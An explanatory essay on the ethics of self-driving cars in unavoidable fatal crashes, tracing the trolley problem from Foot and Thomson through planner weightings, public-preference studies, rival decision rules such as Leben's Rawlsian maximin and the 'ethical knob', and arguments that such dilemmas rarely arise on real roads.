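# Self-driving cars and fatal choices: what the public prefers, how judgements are combined, and how moral distance is measured

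## What choice might a self-driving car have to make?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Such cars already carry passengers on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The American company Waymo alone has driven more than 200 million miles this way, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Nearly all the decisions made on those miles are routine, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or when to pull out at a junction. But much of the moral debate about self-driving cars concerns the rarer decision of whom to put at risk when the car cannot avoid a crash.

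Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing with three pedestrians on it. If the car stays in its lane, it will kill the pedestrians. If it swerves, it will hit a concrete wall beside the road and kill its one passenger. This is a *fatal dilemma*, a situation in which every action open to the car will, as far as anyone can tell, kill someone, and who dies depends on the action. Researchers dispute how much attention such rare cases deserve, but the car will hit either the pedestrians or the wall even if its makers never considered the choice.

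### The runaway tram

The case grew out of an argument about abortion. Britain legalised abortion in 1967 (Edmonds, *Thought experiment 10*, 2025), and in the same year the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot published *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The paper examines a principle that Catholic thinkers applied to abortion, which holds that a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to aim at that harm, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

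Foot tested the doctrine on pairs of cases. She began with a pilot whose plane is about to crash and who must decide whether to steer towards a less inhabited area. She then replaced him with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only choose which of two narrow tracks to take. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. She compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and want a culprit for a crime. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both men can save five people at the expense of one, yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one workman, while most of us find the judge's option appalling.

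One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, on which the driver merely foresees a death while the judge needs one. Foot had once found this convincing but no longer did. She proposed instead that people have *negative duties*, to refrain from injuring others, and *positive duties*, to bring them aid, and that the negative ones are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he faces a conflict between two negative duties and should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one man to aid others, so his conflict is between a negative duty and a positive one. To test the two explanations against each other, she imagined a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but only by releasing lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. No one aims at the sixth patient's death, so the doctrine gives no reason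 against making the gas. Making it still seems wrong, and the distinction between injury and aid explains why.

The puzzle arises from comparing two cases with the same death toll and opposite verdicts, not from the driver's choice itself, as Lillehammer stresses in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, goes further and denies that Foot's tram case is, strictly speaking, a moral dilemma. This matters because later surveys about cars adopted the tram case and mostly dropped the judge's.

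The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in 1976. In *The Trolley Problem*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, Thomson (1985) replaced the judge with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for his organs. She then built further cases, each keeping the numbers at five and one but changing some other fact.

In *Bystander at the Switch* the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can either let the trolley kill five people or divert it and kill one. If killing one were worse than letting five die, she would have to do nothing. Thomson thought she may divert the trolley, and so rejected that rule. Perhaps, then, the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses the young man as a mere means. He can save no one without the young man's body, whereas the bystander could save the five even if the side track were empty. Thomson answered with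 a case in which the side track loops back to the main one, and only the body of the single workman stops the trolley from reaching the five. The bystander now needs him there, just as the surgeon needs his donor, yet a few extra yards of track hardly seem to make turning the trolley wrong. In *Fat Man*, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, and everybody Thomson asked said that one may not do this.

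Her own solution in 1985 was that a person may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, provided that the means of doing so do not themselves infringe the victim's rights. Turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights, but shoving a man does. She admitted that she did not find it clear why morality should contain such an exemption, and in 2008 she changed her mind about the bystander. A summary from Oxford University Press gives her reasoning. Suppose the bystander could also turn the trolley onto herself. Morality would not require her to do so, but if she is unwilling to sacrifice herself, she may not sacrifice the lone workman instead. Taking away her option of self-sacrifice should not make it acceptable to sacrifice him.

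### From a driver to a rule

A self-driving car with failed brakes looks more like Foot's driver than Thomson's bystander, since a car that stays in its lane runs the pedestrians down itself. On Foot's account, that favours the choice that causes fewer deaths. The difficulty is that the one person who would die if the car swerved is its passenger. Foot allowed that it may matter whether a victim is uninvolved in the threatened disaster, and it is not obvious whether this passenger is, having asked for the journey but done nothing to the brakes. The pilot example that Foot discarded is in some ways a closer parallel, because the pilot would presumably die too, as Lillehammer remarks in a footnote.

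The tram and the car also differ in who decides and when. The tram driver has moments to decide and acts once. A March 2026 essay in ZDNet Korea describes the car's choice as one that engineers settle in a meeting room, long before any accident, and says that no choice they make there is neutral. If they program the car to swerve, they approve a killing in advance, and if they program it never to intervene, they give up in advance on people it could have saved. The engineers are not in danger themselves, so they are always deciding that someone else will bear the harm, which should worry them if Thomson's later argument is sound. But unlike a panicking driver, they have time to think, consult others and publish their reasons.

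The decision then goes into every car that runs the software. If each car had a one-in-a-million chance (an invented figure) of meeting a fatal dilemma in a given year, an individual owner could reasonably ignore the risk. But in a fleet of a million cars, the chance that at least one would meet such a dilemma would be about 63 per cent within a year and above 99 per cent within five. Whoever writes the rule is in effect setting a policy, and has to consider everyone it will eventually affect rather than one passenger and three pedestrians.

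*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a guide to teaching the subject, includes a classroom exercise that asks students what a self-driving car should optimise in a potential collision. The options are the total number of lives, the lives of the occupants, the insurance payout, the benefit or harm to the company that built or sold the car, or something else. The students noticed that each choice served a particular group. The exercise then asks who should decide, and names ethicists, mathematicians, the car company and the owner as candidates. That question is far from settled, and the public at large is another candidate.

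### How the car plans, and where a moral weight could go

Any moral rule for a self-driving car would have to fit into its software, which perceives, predicts and plans over and over during every journey. On Waymo's cars, lidar (a laser scanner) measures the shape of the surroundings, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the software merges these signals into a picture of the objects nearby, predicts what other road users will do, and generates *trajectories*, the paths the car could take over the next moments. A separate layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that risks a collision. Neither Waymo post explains what happens when every available trajectory risks a collision.

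A research planner from Munich makes the weighing explicit. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, let the software generate many trajectories and compute, for each one, the risk to every person involved. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner sorts the trajectories by whether they are physically possible, free of collisions and below a maximum acceptable risk, keeps the best class available, and drives the one with the lowest cost. In normal traffic the cost includes comfort and progress towards the destination. When no acceptable trajectory remains, only risk counts:

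$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk across everyone, $J_E$ measures how unequally the risk falls, and $J_M$ is the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely. $J_R$ reduces how much the risk to people who caused the danger counts. The $w$'s are the moral weights, which somebody has to choose.

At the crossing, suppose that anyone in the car's path faces a 0.9 probability of collision and a harm of 1, everyone else faces no risk, and nobody is to blame. The average risk is 2.7 ÷ 4 = 0.675 if the car stays in lane and 0.9 ÷ 4 = 0.225 if it swerves. The inequality term is 0.45 and the worst harm is 1 in both cases. Only the average differs, so the planner swerves into the wall as long as $w_B$ is above zero. Now suppose the planner counts the passenger's risk *k* times as heavily as a pedestrian's. The total weighted risk is then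 0.9*k* for swerving and 2.7 for staying, so once *k* exceeds 3 the car stays in lane and protects its passenger, even though its sensors and predictions are unchanged.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner with equal weights through 2,000 simulated scenarios, alongside a "selfish" version that minimised only the car's own risk. The car faced similar risk under both, but other road users, above all pedestrians and cyclists, faced clearly lower risk with equal weights. This advantage was much harder to see in the simulated accidents, though there were few of them. The researchers used equal weights only as an example, leaving the real ones to a "social consensus" among road users, and they propose user studies as the next step.

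Other designs put the weight elsewhere. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a language model to set a planner's weights, much like a dial, to whole numbers from 0 to 10 based on a description of the scene and the user's wishes. Commercial cars have moved away from formulas that people can read. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the cars of Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all run on models trained end to end, meaning that one learning process shapes every step from sensor data to driving. In such a car, a moral weight would have to enter through training, where the model receives rewards and penalties for its actions in simulation. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, do this by training an agent to drive well while keeping an ethical cost, based on collision probability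 and severity of harm, below a set limit.

### Preferences, rankings and features

If the weights are to come from the public, researchers need a way to record what people think. A group experiment in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) asked whether a car with one passenger should swerve, stay on course, or pick at random when it comes upon ten pedestrians and cannot stop in time. Wanting the car to swerve rather than stay on course is a *preference* between those two options. Putting all three in order, such as swerve, then random, then stay, is a *ranking*, and three options allow six rankings. Either answer is a *stated preference*, a record of what a person says should happen in a hypothetical case, though the same person might buy a car that does the opposite.

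A self-driving car needs preferences because prohibitions alone can't settle a fatal dilemma. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, distinguish preferences from hard constraints, which rule options out, and give a ban on killing as an example of a hard constraint. If every option would kill someone, the ban rules them all out and leaves the car with no instruction.

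People's answers depend on both the personal and the structural features of the case. *Personal features* are traits of the people at risk, such as age, gender, fitness and social status. *Structural features* are traits of the situation, such as how many people are in danger, whether they are passengers, and whether the car must swerve to spare them. Thomson's cases vary almost only structural features, while the Moral Machine, a well-known online experiment, varied both. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age and gender out of their harm estimates, citing ethics committees and the law in many countries, and instead use speed, mass, angle and area of impact. A car could also count people more reliably than it could estimate their ages, let alone their social status.

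### Asking, combining and measuring

In a small study, *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 scenarios in which a car must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They showed human raters pairs of trajectories and asked which was more ethically appropriate. A statistical model turned the answers into a score for each action, assuming that the chance of a rater preferring one action to another depends on the gap between the two actions' scores. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a one-point lead means about 73 per cent. The researchers then trained a driving policy mainly on those scores. It picked the action with the fewest casualties in 42.5 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 90.3 per cent for a policy trained without the human answers.

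Mbrice and colleagues conclude that their raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives. They may be right, but they had only two raters, both from a college population, and they also report that the scoring model overfitted to noise in the raters' answers. The trained policy never swerved left, although swerving left would have caused the fewest casualties in half of the scenarios. The results therefore don't show whether the policy's choices reflect what people value or what the software failed to learn.

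Basing a self-driving car's choices on people's moral judgements involves three tasks. Researchers first have to ask many people what they think is right, using questions whose answers also apply outside the survey. They then have to combine conflicting judgements into one rule for the whole fleet. *Social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how to do this, developed around elections with many voters and a few candidates, but Greene and colleagues point out that artificial agents often face few voters and many candidates. Finally, the rule has to cover cases that no one has judged, because there are too many to vote on. Just ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 different groups of people at risk, which gives more than half a million possible pairings of one group against another.

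The remaining task is to measure moral distance. The 42.5 per cent is a crude measure of how far a learned rule is from a stated principle, and it treats a choice that leads to one extra death the same as one that leads to five. Better measures could also compare the preferences of two countries, or show how close a new case is to one that people have already judged.

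## What rules have philosophers proposed for the car?

Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have proposed several rules for fatal dilemmas, and the rules conflict even in simple cases. Suppose that in the earlier crossing case, with failed brakes, one passenger and three pedestrians, nobody's death is certain and the software can estimate each person's chance of survival.

| Action | Passenger survives | Each pedestrian survives | Expected deaths |
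|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.60 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.75 |
| Stay | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 + 3 × 0.50 = 1.51 |

The expected number of deaths is everyone's chances of dying added together. A figure of 0.75 means that 100 crashes like this one would kill about 75 people.

### Counting expected deaths

Under the simplest rule, the car takes the action with the fewest expected deaths, so here it swerves. Noah Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) sets out an early version that weighs the severity of each outcome as well as its likelihood. In Goodall's example, a bus suddenly enters the lane of a car on a bridge. The car can veer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle, or hit the bus head-on in a moderate crash. If it takes a third path, the two vehicles will crash severely unless the bus corrects its course, which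 it probably won't. The software would have to work out the possible outcomes of each path, how likely they are and how far to trust those estimates. Goodall considers this the hardest part technically, and judging severity the hardest part morally. Counting only deaths avoids the moral difficulty but ignores non-fatal injuries.

The argument for the rule supposes that you know you will be one of the four people but not which one. Your chance of death would then be 19 per cent if the car swerved (0.75 ÷ 4) and 38 per cent if it stayed. Engineers write the software before anyone knows who will be standing where, so this is close to everyone's real position. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected trading victims off against each other but allowed some of this reasoning. According to *What should AI see?* (2022), the commission held that general programming to reduce injuries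 may be justifiable, because such programming singles nobody out and lowers the risk to every road user equally.

Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, appeals to Kant's ban on using people merely as means, since the car would sacrifice people who never agreed to it. This objection doesn't fit the example very well, because the wall would stop the car just as effectively if the passenger seat were empty, so the pedestrians don't need the passenger in the way that Thomson's surgeon needs his donor. His better objection, taken from the political philosopher John Rawls, is that adding up harms ignores the distinction between persons. Swerving lowers the passenger's chance of survival by 59 percentage points and raises each pedestrian's by only 45. No single pedestrian has as much at stake as the passenger, so the total favours swerving only because there are three pedestrians.

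Bracanović also thinks that utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, should reject the rule by their own standard. He compares it to the philosopher John Harris's imaginary "survival lottery", in which a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person whenever the organs would save two or more patients. Most utilitarians would oppose such a scheme because of the terror it would cause, and Bracanović expects similar distress if a car might sacrifice anyone who happened to cross the wrong street. He acknowledges that people already live with the risk that a car will kill them at random, and that this rule would lower it. He answers that people may care less about the statistics than about making their own life-or-death decisions, though he leaves open how much fear the rule would cause.

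### Leaving the danger where it is

Another rule forbids the car from redirecting harm onto anyone it was not already threatening. In the example, the car stays on course because the pedestrians are already in its path and the passenger is almost safe.

Some rules protect a bystander even at the expense of the people in the vehicle. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* describes a driver whose full school bus is about to hit an obstacle, which would kill everyone on board. German law does not justify saving the children by running over a pedestrian on the pavement, although it may excuse the driver. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) reports that the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio rejects utilitarian programming because the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others.

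*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) turns a cruder version into an algorithm with one instruction, to keep to the intended course whether or not a collision is unavoidable. The paper attributes this approach to Kant, but his ban on using people merely as means has little to do with staying in lane. Taken literally, the instruction would keep the car on a collision course even if it could swerve into a hedge instead.

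Any such rule depends on a difference between doing harm and letting it happen, but a programmer can't easily claim to be letting anything happen. Contissa and colleagues accept that a human driver may have a legal justification for staying on course and killing several pedestrians instead of swerving into one passer-by. They doubt that a programmer who chose the same outcome in advance would have one, because the programmer would deliberately be sacrificing the larger number. Foot's tram driver is also a problem for such a rule, because hardly anyone objects when he redirects harm onto a workman who was in no danger.

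Bracanović proposes building cars with no rules for choosing one human life over another. He concedes that a mandatory rule of minimising harm would save more people, but thinks the extra lives do not make up for the moral damage. However, if a car with no rules for choosing between lives brakes in its lane by default, it does the same thing in the example as a car programmed not to redirect harm, and its makers could have predicted that.

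### Asking who created the danger

It seems unfair that someone who took no risks should die to protect someone who did, which supports a rule of protecting the people who did not create the danger. Contissa and colleagues find a similar idea in the legal defence of necessity, which can excuse a person for harming others to escape a serious danger, but only if that person did not voluntarily cause it. The Munich planner's discount for people who caused the risk follows the same idea, and in both cases responsibility is one consideration among several.

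Used alone, this rule doesn't settle the example until we know who created the danger. The car stays on course if the pedestrians ran out against a red light, and swerves if the passenger ignored a brake warning that morning. If a part that looked sound failed, nobody is to blame and the car needs another rule, unless travelling in a heavy machine already counts as creating the danger.

A rule based on fault can give results that are hard to accept, even when it is clear who is at fault. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez describe a case from the Moral Machine in which two men, a girl and a boy are crossing on red, while three elderly people and a man are crossing on green. The car must hit one group or the other. Under a fault-based rule, it would hit the group with the children, who are the least responsible for understanding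 traffic lights. Death is also a very harsh penalty for jaywalking, and the car would have to impose it within a fraction of a second, before anyone could explain why they crossed.

### Putting passengers first

In 2016 two representatives of Mercedes-Benz said publicly that the company's driverless cars would protect their passengers in a collision, as Leben (2019) recounts in *Ethics for Robots*. One of them, the safety manager Christoph von Hugo, reasoned that if only one death can be prevented with certainty, the car should save the person inside. In the example, a car with this priority stays, since that gives the passenger a 0.99 chance of survival. But von Hugo's argument only works when the car has much less information about what will happen to everyone else than about its passenger. Here it has estimates for all four people, and staying results in 1.5 expected pedestrian deaths.

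Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, give a more careful argument. A passenger may regard the car as a proxy that acts on her behalf, and so expect it to favour her and her family, as she would. Evans and colleagues count this partiality as one morally relevant factor among others. On their account, every road user has a claim on the car's behaviour, the strength of a claim depends partly on how badly that person could be hurt, and the car acts on the strongest claim. A pedestrian, who has no seatbelt or airbags, can therefore have a stronger claim than the passenger.

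Buyers have reason to want a car that favours its passengers as much as possible, and surveys suggest that many would prefer to ride in a car that protects them. Bracanović quotes an illustration by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who imagine two companies whose cars both eliminate 80 per cent of road deaths. The remaining deaths are split equally between passengers and pedestrians with one company's cars, while with the other's, nine pedestrians die for every passenger. Many customers choose the second company, and the risk to pedestrians grows until it is unacceptably unfair, even though each buyer has only chosen the car that is safer for its passengers.

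### Drawing lots

The car could also choose at random. Whatever its faults, Harris's survival lottery takes life-or-death decisions out of the hands of individual doctors, and a lottery in the car would take them out of the hands of engineers. It would also share the danger between the passenger and the pedestrians. A fair coin toss between swerving and staying on course would give the passenger about a 70 per cent chance of survival and each pedestrian about 73 per cent.

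However, tossing a coin would raise the expected deaths to 1.13, 50% more than swerving. Weighting the coin three to one in favour of the pedestrians, as if each person held one lottery ticket, would lower the figure to 0.94, still more than swerving. A lottery makes more sense as a tie-break, and Contissa and colleagues suggest it as one option when equal numbers of passengers and outsiders are at risk.

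### Leben's Rawlsian rule

Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, proposes an alternative to minimising deaths, based on the work of Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He argued that they would choose the arrangement that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, a principle known as *maximin*. In Leben's version, people do not know whether they are the passenger or a pedestrian, and they choose how to distribute the chances of survival.

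The car estimates everyone's survival chance under each action and takes the action whose lowest chance is highest. In one example, the lowest chance is the passenger's 0.40 if the car swerves and a pedestrian's 0.50 if it stays on course. The car therefore stays on course, although this doubles the expected deaths.

Small changes in the estimated chances of survival can reverse the decision under Leben's rule. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a case with four pedestrians, each of whom has a 0.05 chance of surviving a collision, and a passenger who has a 0.01 chance of surviving a crash into a wall. The rule sends the car into the pedestrians. If the two probabilities are swapped, it sends the car into the wall. A rule that minimised deaths would choose the wall in both cases.

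Leben has changed his rule for breaking ties between the lowest survival chances. In his original version, the car ignores every instance of the tied value and compares the lowest chances that remain. Suppose one action gives three people survival chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, while another gives them 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The car ignores every 0.5, compares 0.9 with 0.8 and picks the first action, although the second is better for one person and worse for nobody. In his 2019 book, Leben switched to *leximin*, which removes only one instance of the tied value from each action at a time. The car then compares 0.5 with 0.8 and picks the second action. If the actions still tie after every value has been compared, it chooses at random.

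One objection Leben considers is that the rule treats all survivors alike, whether they have six years left to live or sixty. He points out that designers could add expected years of healthy life, but the car would then need access to strangers' health data, which Philosophical Disquisitions regards as a serious drawback for society. The rule also favours people who are more likely to die in a crash, since the car in the example protects its passenger only because hitting the wall would be so dangerous. In theory this gives people a reason to skip their seatbelts, though the dilemmas are so rare that doing so would be foolish. To the objection that the rule leads to extra deaths, Leben replies that any moral rule will have some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That is true, but it is no reason to prefer this rule to one with fewer deaths.

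The veil of ignorance may not support Leben's rule. Contissa and colleagues imagine a car that will kill one pedestrian with probability 0.9 if it stays on course, or each of three passers-by with probability 0.6 if it swerves. Leben's rule makes it swerve. Yet someone with an equal chance of being any of the four would face a 0.45 chance of dying if the car swerved and only 0.225 if it stayed, so it is hard to see why a rational person would agree to swerving. Having faced a risk of 0.6 rather than 0.9 is also no comfort to those who die. Contissa and colleagues find the rule more plausible, though still very debatable, for injuries that differ in severity, such as a choice between one person losing the use of both legs and three people each losing the use of one.

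Leben objects that this kind of averaging allows the happiness of many to outweigh the suffering of one. He thinks numbers should count only when the people on each side stand to gain or lose the same amount. But the objection is much less pressing in a crash, where the larger group also stands to lose their lives.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling argues against Leben's rule in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Rawls's parties divide up *primary goods*, things that anyone would want whatever their plans. Survival is plausibly such a good, but Keeling finds it less obvious that a probability of survival is one. People behind Leben's veil are choosing between gambles, and Keeling applies an axiom from the standard theory of how to make such choices rationally. Suppose you prefer A to B and B to C. According to the axiom, you should give up a guaranteed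 B for a gamble that yields A with probability 1 − *ε* and C with probability *ε*, if *ε* is small enough. Someone who follows maximin refuses the gamble however small *ε* gets, because its worst outcome is still C. They would not, for example, cross a quiet street to collect a fortune, because there is a tiny chance of being killed on the way.

Keeling also observes that leximin saves the greater number when the car knows exactly who will die. Suppose that swerving is certain to kill the passenger and staying is certain to kill the three pedestrians. The lowest survival chance is zero either way, so leximin sets aside one zero from each side and compares the next-lowest chances. These are 1 for swerving and 0 for staying, so the car swerves. But if each pedestrian has a 0.01 chance of surviving when the car stays, the lowest chances are 0 for swerving and 0.01 for staying, and the car drives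 into all three. I can't see what moral difference that one percentage point could make. That such a small change reverses the decision seems a more serious problem for Leben than the extra deaths alone.

Leben's rule is also awkward because it compares only the actions themselves and draws lots only when they tie. If the aim is to maximise the lowest survival chance, a lottery would beat either action in the original example. Staying leaves each pedestrian with a 50 per cent chance of survival, while a lottery that made the car swerve 47 per cent of the time would give everyone about 71 per cent before the draw.

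Rawls's principles can also support a different rule. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) takes them to mean that everyone has a right to as much safety as is compatible with the safety of others, and that differences in safety should benefit those most at risk. If "most at risk" refers to pedestrians as a group, because they lack the protection of a car, the rule favours swerving in the example.

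### One setting for everyone, or a knob in each car

Owners might choose a rule for their own cars, or the state might impose one on everybody. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for a single mandatory setting, because individual choice would lead to a *prisoner's dilemma*. In such a dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but when everyone acts selfishly, all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

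The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose you will be one of the four people in such a crash and are equally likely to be any of them. Whether you survive depends on your own car's setting if you are the passenger, and on someone else's if you are a pedestrian.

| Your car's setting | Everyone else's setting | Your chance of dying |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | Fewest deaths | 19% |
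| Protect passenger | Fewest deaths | 4% |
| Fewest deaths | Protect passenger | 53% |
| Protect passenger | Protect passenger | 38% |

The selfish setting lowers your own risk from 19 to 4 per cent if the others choose the generous setting, and from 53 to 38 per cent if they choose the selfish one. But if everyone chooses the selfish setting, everyone faces a risk of 38 per cent instead of 19. Gogoll and Müller expect that even people who start with the generous setting would switch once they saw others taking advantage of them. In passages that Bracanović quotes, they call for a government standard that requires manufacturers to minimise harm for everyone affected.

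The argument assumes that people take turns in both roles. With these numbers, someone who would be the passenger in more than about 43 per cent of such crashes is safer if every car is selfish. A commuter who drives everywhere and seldom walks may well be in that position, and would need some other reason, such as fairness, to accept the mandatory setting. Bracanović also objects that the state would be taking an ethical decision away from individuals when it matters most. The German commission likewise thought it paternalistic for a state to prescribe the correct ethical choice in life-or-death situations.

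Contissa and colleagues would leave the choice to the passenger. Their "ethical knob" has three settings: altruistic (save others first), impartial (treat everyone equally) and egoistic (save the passenger first). The setting only matters when the passenger's life is at stake. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, it minimises deaths whatever the setting.

They also describe a continuous version, because real crashes involve probabilities. The passenger chooses a weight *x* between 0 and 1 for their own life, and other people's lives get a weight of 1 − *x*. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and staying has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian. The weighted harm is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 0.7, the weighted harm of staying would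 be 0.28, so the car would stay. With equal weights, it would still swerve. In the four-person example, if the weighted risks to everyone are added up, the car stays once *x* is above about 0.70.

The knob's main attraction is legal. A driver who kills others to save their own life can often plead necessity, but a programmer who is in no danger may not be able to. Contissa and colleagues argue that the plea may apply again if the passenger makes the choice. They add that the passenger might still have to pay compensation, and should pay a higher insurance premium for a selfish setting.

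The knob also brings back the prisoner's dilemma, and its extreme settings are hard to defend. At *x* = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10 per cent risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and leave each legal system to limit how selfish a setting may be. Such a limit would return much of the choice to the state. With a limit of 0.65, for instance, every car would swerve in the four-person example, whatever its owner preferred.

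Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues argue that whether owners may alter their cars' algorithms is a political question, not a moral one. In their view, morality concerns what an individual should do about other people's interests, while politics concerns what a group should do about its shared ends. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, argue that a common rule is hard to justify because citizens of liberal democracies hold many reasonable but incompatible religious and philosophical views. A mandatory rule based only on utilitarianism, or only on Rawls's theory, would apply to many people who reasonably reject its justification, including pedestrians who have never bought a car.

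## Do such choices arise on real roads?

To follow any of these rules, a car would need a lot of information about a crash before it happened. In the four-person example, the software has detected that the brakes have failed, has correctly identified the only two options, and has the correct probability that each person would survive under each option. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defines a *trolley case* more strictly, as one in which the car has two possible actions, the consequences of both are known in advance, and neither action can satisfy everyone whose interests are at stake. Several philosophers and many people in the car industry doubt that such cases arise in real traffic, or that they arise often enough to matter.

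### Reasons to doubt the dilemma

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made an early version of this argument in 2016, and *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) restates it. People who discuss the runaway trolley know exactly who will die on each track, whereas people who program a car have only probabilities and often don't know how bad the harm would be. People who discuss the trolley also set blame aside. If a student asks whether pushing the man off the bridge would mean prison, the teacher usually says that this is beside the point, but after a real crash, legal responsibility is one of the first things everyone asks about. Google accepted part of the responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016. That same year, Tesla denied any responsibility for the death of a man whose car, running on Autopilot, hit a white truck that its sensors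 had failed to distinguish from a bright sky.

Keeling reports another objection, from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can probably avoid the dilemma. If it is going too fast to avoid it, it probably lacks the control to choose whom to hit.

Even a car with some control might have only one sensible option. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip the road and how little information the car will have. A tyre has limited grip, and any grip used for turning is unavailable for braking. If a car doing 30 mph brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, with a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, it reaches her at about 14 mph, with less than a quarter of its original energy. If the car swerved instead, any collision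 would be at a higher speed. Davnall limits the argument to cases with a single vehicle, since other traffic complicates matters, and Nyholm notes that it assumes a car in working order. The argument would apply to the crossing example if the brakes had not failed.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects to the idea that the car makes one big decision. She expects self-driving cars to use some form of *partially observable Markov decision process*, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information. Since the car never knows the true state of the road, it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it as new sensor readings arrive. A *policy* matches beliefs to actions, and the best policy earns the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. This model has no single moment of choice like the one in which Foot's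 driver picks a track, because a car that ends up too close to a pedestrian got there through many small decisions about speed and position. Roff adds that a learning system would have to practise fatal dilemmas hundreds or perhaps thousands of times, and that engineers would first have to specify which outcomes were right, since the training cannot determine this.

In August 2026 David Twohig, a former Waymo engineer, called the dilemma a myth. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, he thinks that a self-driving car should in theory always be able to prevent an accident. Good driving prevents many emergencies, but a car cannot control what other people do.

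### What an imaginary crash can still show

Keeling argues that even if cars will never meet a trolley case, that does not make such cases irrelevant. The ideal gas law describes many real gases well, although it assumes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide, and no real gas has such particles. An imaginary crash could likewise isolate one morally relevant feature that real crashes share.

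Keeling gives the example of a motorcyclist who is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake and let the rider hit the crowd, or it could accelerate into the rider, killing him but deflecting the skid. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, so something else must matter too, presumably the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The case is far-fetched, but it still counts against the view that a car's only goal should be to minimise harm.

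Keeling answers the point about uncertainty with the standard theory of decisions under risk. The car gives each possible state of the world $\omega_i$ a probability $cr(\omega_i)$, gives the outcome $x_i$ of acting in that state a moral value $u(x_i)$, and picks the action with the highest total:

$$\sum_i cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 2 per cent chance of stepping out, and will die if she does and the car keeps its speed. The engineers have valued that outcome at −100 and the delay from braking at −1 (both figures are invented). Keeping speed scores 0.02 × −100 = −2, which is worse than −1, so the car brakes. If they had valued her death at only −40, keeping speed would score −0.8 and the car would drive on. The 2 per cent reflects uncertainty about whether she will step out, but somebody still has to choose the values, and Keeling thinks trolley cases help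 with that.

Trolley cases help less than he suggests, because most of them compare deaths with other deaths, whereas the car at the kerb has to compare a small chance of a death with a short delay. An engineer cannot use verdicts about trolley cases to decide whether to enter −40, −100 or −1,000,000.

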